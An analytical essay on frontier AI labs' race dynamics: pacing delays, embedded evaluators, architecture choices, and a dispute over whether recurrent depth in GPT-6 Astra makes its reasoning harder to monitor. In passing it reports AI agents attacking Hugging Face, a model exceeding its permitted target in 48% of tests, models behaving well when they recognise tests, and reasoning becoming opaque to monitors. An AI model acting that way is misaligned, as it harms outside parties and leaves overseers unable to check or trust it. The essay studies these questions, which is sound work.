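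The six-week delay is a larger sacrifice. Anthropic has moved pretraining from November to January at the earliest, mainly to allow time to secure the model's weights and improve the model's alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling this "very substantial" when the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. His assessment fits the Epoch Capabilities Index, where six weeks of progress is nearly 3 points, more than GPT-6 Astra's initial lead over Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from capability work to alignment, security and safeguards, on top of dozens who have already moved.

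Häggström thinks that a company on course to destroy the world should delay doing so in any way it can, whatever its rivals do. Amodei answers that stopping is "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the benefits are great, and he believes that people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. Their disagreement is therefore mostly about how dangerous the current path is. A two-week delay will seem absurd to anyone who shares Häggström's estimate of the risk, but on Amodei's estimate even six weeks may be a considerable sacrifice.

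### How governments and critics responded

Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella agreed with Amodei's first essay within hours, according to Parekh. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the labs their chips, did not. Washington then called the idea a hoax. Bessent had already ruled out a pause because China would not join one.

The labs' short lead over China makes his worry understandable. Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than six to 12 months. If American labs lost 60 to 90 days with every generation and Chinese labs never slowed down, the lead would last between two and six generations. Amodei therefore combines his speed limit with tighter export controls on chips. But this is awkward for the third step of his plan, which requires Beijing to cooperate on safety while the United States tries to keep China behind. The two governments have at least set up a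 hotline for reporting AI incidents.

The US government has been friendlier to inspections than to a slowdown. Amodei credits the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with recommending steps similar to his embedded evaluators. OpenAI has adopted embedded evaluators too. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, announced a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The pilot is a decent but imperfect example of the race to the top. It came two months after Anthropic's commitment, but OpenAI's own agents had just broken into another company, so OpenAI had plenty of reason to invite inspectors anyway.

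Labs that want to agree on a slower pace also face a legal problem. Competition law is meant to stop rivals from jointly holding back their products, and Lawfare argues that a coordinated pause may be both the industry's most valuable safety measure and the one most likely to raise antitrust concerns. Amodei says that some forms of coordination will need government support. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action among the labs, together with government measures that change their incentives. About 1,300 people from the major Western labs have signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. So when the government refuses to help, the labs lose some of their voluntary options too.

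Critics object that a company near the front should not set the pace for everyone else. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, argues that slowing the frontier "functions like a moat", meaning it protects the leaders from competition. Vonk points out that Anthropic chooses its evaluators, writes their contract and can remove commercially sensitive material from what they publish, but can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavorable.

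The complaint about evaluators is fair, and having a government agency choose them would largely resolve it. It is less clear that the plan would shield the leading labs from competition. Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a lab further back could keep going at full speed and catch up, which is the opposite of what a monopolist would want. The plan could still protect the leaders, because tests and inspections might be too expensive for a smaller lab that has just reached the frontier, and export controls would hold back Chinese labs whatever their safety record.

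### Whether the labs are in a trust dilemma

Amodei accepts a short wait alone and wants a long one for everybody. This position fits a trust dilemma and a prisoner's dilemma equally well, because a lab in either would ask for a law that binds everyone. Only a lab in a prisoner's dilemma would then want to break the law in secret, but it would say the same things in public as a lab that planned to comply.

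The pauses are better evidence because the labs gave something up, which is hard to explain if they care only about finishing first. But a company whose agents have just attacked an outside business has selfish reasons to stop and fix the problem, so OpenAI's pauses reveal little about how it would treat a cooperative rival. Anthropic's six-week delay is somewhat stronger evidence, because Amodei says that no incident or credible threat of one prompted it. Still, the delay is partly meant to protect the weights from thieves, which also protects Anthropic's position in the race. Investors also didn't clearly punish the company, which had gone public less than two weeks earlier. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, though a single morning's price is weak evidence.

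The labs have been slower to match each other's delays than each other's inspections. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that when OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require one. Two weeks later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1. By mid-September Amodei was urging every lab to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it, and he acknowledged that Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents. On the day Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, Altman and Brockman said it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI", although they also want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

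None of this shows what the labs would do if they trusted one another, because each has slowed down without a promise that the others would too. A 60-day wait that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all agreed to would be a much better test. Embedded evaluators could make such an agreement possible, since people with an employee's access have a reasonable chance of noticing if a lab is secretly using its newest model to build the next one.

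## How competition shapes what labs build

Without an agreement to slow down together, each lab has to assume that a rival will release a better model within months. This affects which models a lab builds as well as how fast. A lab with little time to respond will usually improve the design it already has.

### Why leading labs avoid risky designs

A frontier lab can afford only a few of its largest training runs in a year, so researchers first train a series of small models and extrapolate from them. With a familiar design, they know roughly how much the model will improve with more compute. They have no such record for a new design, which may do well only at a small scale. Checking this takes a series of ever larger tests, which may not finish before rivals release their next models.

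The new design also has to run well on the chips the lab has already bought or rented. Engineers have spent years tuning the code that runs transformers, so even a better design may start out slower.

Suppose that every rival will gain 10 points on some index with its next model. Extending the current design has a 90% chance of gaining 10 points, while a new design has a 30% chance of gaining 40. Either gains nothing if it fails. The new design is better on average, with an expected gain of 12 points against 9. But a lab that mainly wants to be first cares about its chance of ending up ahead:

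| Position before the next model | Chance of being ahead with the current design | Chance of being ahead with the new design |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points ahead | 90% | 30% |
| 15 points behind | 0% | 30% |

The lab that is slightly ahead should keep the current design, even though it is worse on average, while the lab that is far behind should gamble on the alternative. If second place were nearly as good as first, both labs could choose the design with the better average result. When second place is much worse than first, leaders therefore become more cautious about design, but the other labs may take more risks.

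Large labs do run some smaller experiments. Google built Gemini Diffusion, which refines many words at once instead of writing them one after another. It reached 1,479 tokens per second, according to *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* (Dubach, 2026). But chips used for such experiments can't help train a lab's next flagship model.

A leading lab can also let others take the risk of trying new architectures. Rivals can copy a published architecture within weeks, so whoever pays for the failed attempts gets only part of the benefit from the one that works. This leaves much of the risky work to universities, start-ups and labs that are behind. A team led by Renmin University of China, for example, built LLaDA, the first language model with 8 billion parameters to generate text by diffusion. Dubach reports that it matched Meta's Llama 3 model of the same size. Even LLaDA is built on a transformer;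 its new features are how it learns and generates text.

### OpenAI's bets on scaling and self-improvement

OpenAI's Pachocki has described how the company came to focus on scaling. Around 2017, it saw consistent returns to scaling in several research projects. It sought much more compute than it had planned to use and increasingly organized its research around a few very scalable directions. The company believed this was "the only way for us to be at the frontier" and to influence what AGI does to the world.

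OpenAI committed to scale before settling on a particular architecture. The projects that convinced it to scale did not depend on the transformer. One was in robotics, and another used self-play, in which a program learns by competing against copies of itself. The most important in retrospect predicted language with a recurrent network, which reads a text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. This project led to the GPT models.

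Pachocki says OpenAI is focusing on recursive self-improvement, which he calls "a more dramatic form of scaling intelligence with compute", because he believes it is the only way to stay at the frontier from now on. He thinks OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research if it concentrated on that, but it gives priority to self-improvement and to automating alignment research. Even so, GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics benchmarks in September, though it trailed Anthropic's best model in software engineering.

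Pachocki also stresses that he does not necessarily think a great acceleration of AI research is the right choice for the field. OpenAI is working hard on what would speed the field up most because it expects to fall behind otherwise, even though its chief scientist doubts that the field should speed up. This is strong evidence that competition affects research priorities, but weaker evidence about the choice in 2017, because Pachocki was explaining it nine years later. A lab with no rivals might also have invested in scaling after seeing such consistent returns.

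Automating research may strengthen labs' preference for familiar designs, for now. AI agents do best when they can try a change and get a clear score quickly. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for better algorithms, made one piece of code inside Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Another tool, AutoResearch, lets an agent change training code, run a five-minute experiment and try again. Dubach reports that it found about 20 improvements to code that its author, Andrej Karpathy, had already tuned carefully. These useful gains all came from improving existing designs. Fortune reported that high-level research planning makes up only a minimal share of the work that OpenAI researchers hand to agents. If agents learn to run months-long research programs by themselves, they could instead weaken the preference for familiar designs by making unusual ones much easier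 to test.

Pachocki writes that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify. Labs also compare themselves with one another on easily measured abilities, so they have little competitive reason to correct the imbalance.

Competition can shape a product without changing the underlying network. When OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, it hid the chain of thought from users, mainly for safety. If users could see the reasoning, OpenAI would be under pressure to train it to look good, which would make it less useful for catching a model that was planning something harmful. Pachocki says a secondary reason was to keep rivals from distilling the model. Safety and competition favored the same design in this case, but they may not always. One fear about recurrent depth is that it would sacrifice readable reasoning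 for performance.

### The bitter lesson

Pachocki's confidence in scale has a well-known precedent. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of the problem. He called the lesson bitter because researchers had favored the methods based on human knowledge.

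In each of his examples, methods that relied on computation or learning beat or replaced methods built on human knowledge. Most researchers in computer chess tried to program an understanding of the game, but the machine that defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, where programs also learned by playing against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition contest, some entrants that built in knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did far more computation. Researchers in computer vision used to program their systems to look for edges and simple shapes, but later switched to networks that learn what to look for.

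Sutton argues that researchers repeat the mistake because they work as if the available computation will stay the same, when it grows enormously over a period only slightly longer than a typical project. Suppose a hand-built trick makes a model as good as one trained with ten times the compute. If training compute grows fourfold a year, as it has in the largest runs, a model without the trick catches up in about 20 months (log 10 / log 4 ≈ 1.7 years). The trick stays valuable only if it keeps working as models grow, as mixture of experts has and hand-written grammar rules did not.

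The lesson supports the labs' preference for scalable methods, but it doesn't explain why they chose the transformer in particular. Recurrent networks and state-space models are also general methods that learn from data instead of relying on hand-written rules, so some other factor must explain the choice.

### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that the available machines often determine which research ideas succeed. An idea wins the hardware lottery if it succeeds because it suits existing chips and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. This complicates Sutton's rule that methods able to use more computation win in the long run, because a method can use more computation only if it needs the kind that existing chips do quickly.

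Neural networks lost this lottery for decades. By the end of the 1980s, researchers had most of the algorithms they needed, including backpropagation, the procedure for calculating how to adjust each weight. But ordinary processors were poor at the huge matrix multiplications that deep networks require, and the popular AI programming languages, LISP and Prolog, were suited to logical rules. In the 2000s, researchers discovered that graphics chips (GPUs), developed for video games and animation, were very good at matrix multiplication. A 2012 Google project used 16,000 processor cores to recognize cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

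The transformer beat older recurrent networks on the same chips. A recurrent network has to finish one token before starting the next, so a text of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 steps in a row. During training, a transformer can process all 1,000 at once because the whole text is already available. Dubach attributes the transformer's success to this parallel processing rather than to theoretical elegance.

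Once an idea has won, it gets harder to beat. Hooker estimated that a next-generation chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, an investment that pays off only if the chip's intended use lasts more than three years. Chip designers therefore optimize for the models that companies already use. Hooker gives the example of the capsule network, a 2017 design meant to recognize objects from different angles, which ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and Google's AI chips. Nobody knows whether capsule networks would have worked well on suitable hardware, and Hooker admits that such questions are hard to answer. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that the industry could neglect text diffusion in the same way.

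*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues, however, that researchers can write algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available and so create a market for them. This argument has become stronger as the largest companies have begun to spend over $100 billion a year and to design their own chips. They could easily afford the $80 million for an unusual chip. The wait of two to three years is a much bigger obstacle, because several model generations pass in that time during a race.

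### What has changed inside the transformer

Labs have kept the transformer but made it much cheaper to run. Their most widespread change is the mixture of experts. In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through the same small network in each layer. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many such networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token.

DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion on any one token. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) describes how it works. The router gives each of 256 experts a score for the current token and picks the best eight, while shared experts process every token to capture general patterns. If *x* is the token's vector, the layer computes

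output = shared(*x*) + Σᵢ *g*ᵢ·expertᵢ(*x*)

where the sum runs over the eight chosen experts and the weights *g*ᵢ come from their scores. The eight make up only about 3% of the 256, but the shared experts, the attention and some other parts always run, so about 5.5% of the whole model (one eighteenth) is active.

If the router kept choosing the same experts, the others would learn little and the chips holding the heavily used ones would become a bottleneck. Training for earlier models penalized uneven use, which could make the models slightly worse. DeepSeek instead slightly raises the scores of underused experts and lowers those of overused ones.

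Using only some of its parameters on each token made DeepSeek-V3 much less expensive to train. Its final training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about $5.5 million, according to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), excluding earlier research. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters, so using all 671 billion on every token would have cost about 18 times as much, or $100 million. That model would presumably also have been better, so Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters, is a fairer comparison. It activates 11 times as many parameters per token as DeepSeek-V3 and does worse on most benchmarks, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Better data and training may account for some of DeepSeek-V3's advantage.

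The idea was not new. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces it to GShard, a Google translation model from 2020, and finds that DeepSeek-V3's architecture was no sudden breakthrough. Labs have since activated a much smaller share of each model:

| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active per token | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | Late 2023 | 46.7 billion | 13 billion | 28% |
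| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base | November 2026 | 280 billion | 14 billion | 5% |

DeepSeek also kept its design once it worked, as could be expected of a lab under time pressure. By mid-2025 it had released six models with the same architecture, including one for proving theorems, so the differences between them came from training.

Attention now needs less memory too. A transformer stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. For a model with 70 billion parameters and a text of a million tokens, Dubach estimates that they take up about 320 gigabytes, more than most hardware can hold. DeepSeek's "latent attention" compresses the keys and values into a shorter vector and stores that instead.

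Attention still has to compare every token with all the earlier ones, and for some years this seemed unavoidable. Dubach cites a proof that the amount of computation must grow with the square of the text's length unless the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a basic conjecture in complexity theory, is false. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI showed that it is false by refuting a weaker version that it implies, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The refutation removes the proof that a faster form of attention can't exist, but it doesn't show how to build one.

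Hybrids replace most of the attention layers with something cheaper, often a state-space layer. Such a layer keeps a summary *h* of fixed size and updates it with each new token *x*:

*h*ₜ = *A*ₜ*h*ₜ₋₁ + *B*ₜ*x*ₜ

*A* sets how much of the old summary to keep, and *B* sets how much of the new token to add. Processing long texts this way takes less memory and computation, but a summary of fixed size loses details, such as the exact wording of a clause 200 pages earlier, so hybrid models keep some attention layers to look them up. If one layer in eight uses attention, the 320-gigabyte store shrinks to about 40 gigabytes.

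Jamba, a model from the Israeli company AI21, has one attention layer for every seven state-space layers and processes text three times as fast as Mixtral. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next has one attention layer for every three layers of DeltaNet, a close relative of state-space layers, and Alibaba kept this proportion in 2026 for Qwen3.8-27B. State-space layers also had to run efficiently on the available hardware before they could spread. In 2024 Albert Gu and Tri Dao showed that a state-space layer and a form of attention are two ways of doing the same computation, which made it possible to run state-space layers mostly as matrix multiplications.

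OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose little about their models, so it is uncertain how widely the frontier labs use these designs. Dubach says that over 60% of the frontier models released in 2025 use a mixture of experts, but doesn't explain the count, which can't include many closed models unless it relies on guesses. For 2026, published designs show that large Chinese companies use both mixtures of experts and hybrids, but they aren't enough to estimate a percentage for the whole frontier.

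### Whether the race is the cause

None of these savings requires a race, because even a company with no competitors would want to cut its running costs. OpenAI spent $2.3 billion on running its models in 2024, by Dubach's figures, compared with at least $500 million for a major training run. And GShard, an early mixture-of-experts model, appeared two years before ChatGPT created a mass market for language models.

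Transformers might also dominate because they work best. A survey by Fichtl and colleagues, which Dubach cites, found that the top ten models on every major benchmark were all transformers. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because nobody has spent as much money and effort on an alternative. A design that only small teams have trained will lose to one that has had billions of dollars and years of tuning, even if it is the better design. Even Sam Altman has said he would bet that there is another architecture that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on its predecessors.

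The explanations make different predictions, which researchers could test:

| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Transformers work best | They beat other designs at equal compute after equal tuning, on several kinds of chips |
| Transformers suit the hardware | Another design overtakes them once it has chips and software made for it |
| Companies want to cut costs | A lab with no close rival adopts the same cheaper designs |
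| Labs fear coming second | Labs try more unusual designs when a binding wait gives all of them more time |

If a law made every lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for further development, as Amodei proposes, researchers could test whether labs used the time to explore. The waits so far are poor tests because they were short and each lab knew its rivals were still working.

The labs' beliefs may influence what they build more than their rivals do. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) blames OpenAI's reckless hacking tests mainly on a conviction that humanity's fate depends on winning a race to superintelligence. Newport, a computer scientist, allows that OpenAI may also have wanted good results before selling shares to the public, but says people connected to the labs have increasingly persuaded him that the conviction is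 sincere. This evidence is secondhand and concerns carelessness in testing more than the choice of a network, but it fits OpenAI's focus on self-improvement. Newport adds that many of the most impressive AI systems, such as those that drive cars or predict the shapes of proteins, have little to do with large language models, so the labs could take other approaches.

On present evidence, labs probably adopted cheaper designs mainly to cut costs, as any business would, and the transformer probably dominates mainly because it performs well on GPUs. The race better explains what researchers work on. A company that only wanted next year's profits would have less reason to put self-improvement ahead of everything else, and Pachocki says OpenAI does so to remain at the frontier. The open labs Alibaba and AI21 have moved further from the standard transformer than the leaders are known to have done,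 which fits the earlier example in which only followers gamble. But if the reports about recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra are right, one of the leaders has changed its network more than outsiders assumed.

### Safe Superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has tried to avoid competitive pressure altogether. Ilya Sutskever founded it with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI, where he had been chief scientist. According to 凤凰网's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company has had one goal, one product and one roadmap from the start. It does not chase benchmark rankings or release frequent updates. It calls this approach "scale in peace", and it published no research for two years.

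The strategy follows from Sutskever's view of the field. He calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and thinks AI is now returning to research. He thinks more data, parameters and compute will still help, but are unlikely to bring another leap like those of the past decade. One of the main problems he sees is that models are much worse than people at generalizing, or applying what they have learned to unfamiliar situations. Dubach reads SSI as a bet on a new architecture. That may be right, but the problem could equally call for a new training method, and SSI has not said which it is pursuing.

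Investors have been patient with SSI. In 2025 they valued it at $32 billion, when it had no revenue and, by Dubach's account, about 20 employees. By August 2026 it had raised $7 billion, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). That is a lot for a company without a product, but Amazon expects to spend as much on capital investment every 12 days.

SSI has nevertheless moved closer to the strategy it set out to avoid. In July 2026 Nvidia took a substantial stake in the company, and SSI said the money would let it increase its compute tenfold within 12 months (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). SSI also gained access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin computing platform (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform*), so it apparently needs the same chips as other labs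 to use whatever it has discovered.

SSI was also preparing a product. The Israeli journalist גלעד (2026), in *השקעה מאנבידיה ומועד השקה*, reported in August that the product was meant to overcome the memory limits of current models and adapt to each user in real time. The investor Gavin Baker had said that SSI planned to release its first model that month. On August 25, Martin Casado of the venture capital firm a16z said he had access to what would be the year's most important new model. He didn't name it, but many people assumed it was SSI's. a16z has invested in SSI, so if they were right, his praise was not independent. SSI does not appear to have released a model since then, at least not with much publicity.

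SSI's first model could be good evidence of how the race affects model design. Its researchers have had two years without customers or release deadlines. If they build another large transformer and train it with the usual methods, that would suggest the other labs chose them because they work. If they have found something different that works better, the other labs may have missed it because they were in a hurry.

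## The dispute over recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reportedly built GPT-6 Astra with recurrent depth, a change to the transformer that lets a model do more computation on each token before writing it. This can improve the model's answers, but it can also leave less written reasoning for people to check. In September 2026, the reports started a dispute over whether OpenAI was giving up some oversight of its models for better performance, and whether rivals would follow.

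### How recurrent depth works

A model with recurrent depth feeds the output of a block of layers back into the same block before moving on, so those layers run more than once per token. According to *Looped Transformers*, an online primer, a block of *k* layers that runs *L* times has an effective depth of *k* × *L* layers, but the model stores weights for only *k* layers.

Raschka cites Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open-weight model that runs its 22 layers twice. It does roughly the work of a 44-layer model but needs no more memory for its weights than a 22-layer one. However, each token takes almost twice as much computation, and the second pass can use only the same weights as the first. Nanbeige's developers stopped at two passes because more passes barely improved the model and made training much slower.

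Recurrent depth goes back at least to the Universal Transformer of 2018. In 2025, Huginn, a research model with 3.5 billion parameters, was trained with an average of 32 loops and could run with 64. Later models have mostly used far fewer. Ouro, also from 2025, used four, and Loopie, a model with 20 billion parameters from July 2026, used two, according to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

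Looping does not necessarily save computation. *Mixture-of-Loops Transformer* (2026) describes a looped model with 700 million parameters that was 1.7 times as efficient with its training text as a standard model of the same size, so it needed only about 59% as much text to reach the same level. But *MoLT(Mixture-of-Loops Transformer)* (2026), a summary on a Korean programmers' forum, points out that the looped models used about twice as much training compute. Matching the standard model would then have taken about 1.2 times as much compute (2 × 0.59). Looping therefore suits a lab that is short of training text or memory, but not one that is short only of compute.

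### Why labs read their models' reasoning

A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers, so on a long problem it has to write down intermediate results in a chain of thought. A model planning something harmful may have to do the same, which gives its developers a chance to notice. Labs therefore use other AI models to read the chain of thought and flag signs of bad intent.

Written reasoning is also useful after something has gone wrong. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn (2026) that it was one of the few ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could work out how the company's agents had attacked Hugging Face (*AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*).

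Loops let a model take more steps between one written token and the next. The intermediate results exist only as long lists of numbers, which people can't simply read. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed a measure called opaque serial depth, roughly the longest chain of steps a model can perform without putting anything into words. All else equal, doubling the number of loops nearly doubles this depth if the looped block contains most of the model's layers.

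### The reports and OpenAI's reply

The dispute began in early September, when The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique that had improved Astra's performance would also make the model reveal less of its thinking. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if this was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". Wildeford called the technique "potentially reckless".

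Pachocki replied within hours that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He wrote that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Kahn reports that OpenAI's researchers said they had limited looping to keep the model's reasoning legible.

Several critics worried less about Astra itself than about what other companies would do next. They feared that OpenAI had made recurrent depth respectable, and that others would extend it until nobody could read their models' reasoning at all. OpenAI's restraint, even if it lasts, does not address this concern.

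OpenAI released Astra on September 3. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the model's safety tests, disclosed that Astra's chain of thought reveals substantially less than those of earlier models. Tomek Korbak, who works on the problem at OpenAI, called this a concerning trend that the company takes very seriously.

Astra also seemed to behave better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI built a test based on the Hugging Face incident, which gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its permitted target. Without its usual safeguards, Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. But a model may behave well only when it recognizes a test, and this is harder to detect when the model reveals less of its reasoning. Apollo Research, one of the outside evaluators, found that Astra often recognized Apollo's tests, and so regarded the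 low rates of misbehavior in them as weak evidence either way.

### Whether the loops are the cause

Raschka considers looping a small architectural change and argues that it does not by itself hide anything. Looping adds computation before the next token, just as extra layers do. A looped model may need less written reasoning, but so may any larger or better model, and nobody accuses labs of hiding a model's thoughts when they add parameters.

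OpenAI's tests partly support him. Most of the drop in readability came from Astra writing shorter chains of thought, and the gap with Sol narrowed when the chains were longer. During reinforcement learning, Astra also became better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture does not explain this. Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights but not its design, so looping can't be the whole explanation.

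However, OpenAI's statement about control does not cover the shorter reasoning, and loops could plausibly contribute to that. Korbak attributes the overall drop to a jump in intelligence and rules out architecture there too. Comparing two versions of the model that differ only in whether they loop would settle the question, but OpenAI does not appear to have published such a comparison.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested what Astra can do without written reasoning. The tasks on which it succeeds half the time would take a person between eight minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. The size of the jump is surprising, because earlier in 2026 the same team's median forecast was that models could pass seven minutes by 2028. The new estimate is rough because Astra came close to the maximum score on the tests.

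Depth might account for a good part of this. The LessWrong post on Astra cites an estimate that models can handle tasks twice as long without written reasoning for every 1.3-fold increase in layers. Doubling the layers would then make the tasks about six times as long (2 = 1.3^2.64, and 2^2.64 ≈ 6). The exact number is uncertain, and repeated layers probably help less than new ones. Still, the estimate suggests that doubling the depth may not be a small change. Pachocki also compared Astra with GPT-4, a model from 2023. A comparison with Sol would be more useful, but Sol's depth is unknown.

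| Question about Astra | What is known |
|---|---|
| Is its reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's? | Yes, by OpenAI's own tests |
| Does it use recurrent depth? | The Information reported it, and OpenAI's researchers said they had limited the technique |
| How deep is it? | Within a factor of two of GPT-4, on Pachocki's word |
| How many loops does it run? | Unknown; the LessWrong post guesses three or four |
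| Did looping make it harder to monitor? | OpenAI's researchers think not, but outsiders can't check |

General improvement is probably the main cause, since OpenAI can compare its models directly and has been frank about the drop. This is not very reassuring, because if better models need less written reasoning whatever their design, avoiding loops would only delay the loss. Pachocki does not list looping among his reasons for relying less on written reasoning. One of his reasons is that models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs. Labs have to supervise those messages, which may indirectly teach a model what to leave out of its reasoning.

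### Whether labs could turn up the loops

Raschka's comparison with larger models leaves out that a lab could train a looped model with a few loops and run more of them later. An ordinary model's depth is fixed after training, and making a deeper one means training more layers, which is slow and expensive. A lab under competitive pressure could therefore give up readable reasoning much faster than it could build a deeper ordinary model.

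So far, large language models have gained little from many loops. Some get worse when they run more loops than they did in training. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) calls one cause "latent overthinking", in which later loops overwrite correct intermediate results and can undo a finished solution. To prevent this, the paper adds a mechanism that learns which earlier results to keep and how much of each update to accept. With it, a model kept improving on very hard Sudoku puzzles past 20,000 steps and solved 97.9% of them. But this model has only 7 million parameters and solves puzzles, so it is very different from a system like Astra.

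Compute also limits the number of loops. Running most of a model's layers 32 times would take roughly 30 times as much compute per token, and users would wait longer for each token. A lab would accept this only if the answers got much better or the model wrote far fewer tokens.

A more radical design would remove the limit on unwritten reasoning. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, 2026) proposes passing a hidden state from each token to the next, so that the written text would no longer have to carry the reasoning. If the recurrent part had 30 layers, the chain of computation would be 30,000 layers long after 1,000 tokens. Zhang acknowledges that any gains in reasoning are still unproven. The LessWrong post describes Astra's likely design as much milder, with loops within each token but no hidden state passed between tokens.

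### Whether rivals copied the design

Two other labs released looped models within 12 weeks of Astra. Willison (2026) quotes both announcements in *GLM-5.4*. On November 20, the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab introduced Inkling 2 Mini, which runs its middle layers three times for every token. Three days later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.4, its new flagship. Researchers at ByteDance coauthored *Mixture-of-Loops Transformer*, which appeared the same week.

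GLM-5.4 shows how quickly a lab can adopt the technique. *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* (Maier, 2026) reports that Z.ai converted its existing GLM-5 base model through further training instead of training a looped model from scratch. The first 26 layers run once, the next 28 run twice and the last 24 run once, so the model stores 78 layers but runs 106 (26 + 2 × 28 + 24). At first the signals grew too large on the second pass, so Z.ai added a gate that controls how much of each update to keep.

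Z.ai tested the idea by comparing versions of a 30-billion-parameter model with and without loops. The looped version used about 10% more training compute. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 19% to 30%, and its score on graduate-level science questions from 48% to 56%. It also wrote 2% to 15% fewer tokens, mainly because its chains of thought were shorter. Z.ai thinks some of the reasoning had moved into the loops. Maier finds this plausible but notes that the extra training could also have contributed. If the same happened in Astra, looping would explain a modest part of its shorter reasoning.

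Z.ai has published much less about its flagship, GLM-5.4. It says the 750-billion-parameter model matches models three to four times its size, but it gave no benchmark scores to support this. GLM-5.4 still writes out its reasoning despite looping, and Z.ai admits that it tends towards "marathon thinking", with very long stretches of reflection and self-correction.

It is unclear whether Astra caused any of this. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *Loop大爆发！中国团队打响AI架构翻身仗* (2026), presents Astra and GLM-5.4 as successive attempts at the same idea. The 81 days between their releases may have been long enough to convert an existing model into a looped one. But Nanbeige and Loopie came out before Astra, and the Chinese start-up FaceMind published a paper on looped models of physical environments in June. Labs were already moving towards loops, and Astra probably gave them more confidence that the technique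 works in frontier models. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic and Google, OpenAI's closest rivals, have adopted it.

Both labs that released looped models treat shorter reasoning as an advantage. Thinking Machines says that Inkling 2 Mini reaches the right answer "with fewer tokens", which customers will like because they pay for tokens and wait for them. But shorter reasoning also gives a monitor less to read. Z.ai next plans to let the model choose how many loops to run, using more for harder tokens, and 新智元 reports that Z.ai will increase both model size and loop depth. The most difficult reasoning, which is often the most important to monitor, could then be the first to disappear from the text.

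Redwood Research proposes that AI companies disclose how much unwritten reasoning their architectures allow, and has developed a version of a measure called opaque serial depth for this purpose. If companies published this figure, they could see whether competitors were limiting such reasoning, and could agree on a limit without revealing the rest of their designs. OpenAI has nearly done this by comparing its model to GPT-4, but rivals can't check the factor of two it gave because it never published GPT-4's design.

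## Whether a new architecture would change who leads

Recurrent depth is easy to adopt because a lab can convert a transformer it already has. A design less like the transformer could make much of what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google know about training models obsolete, and a start-up or a lab that is now far behind might then overtake them. Many other industries have gone through such changes, and researchers understand fairly well why some leading firms survived them and others did not.

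### Why leading firms lose their place

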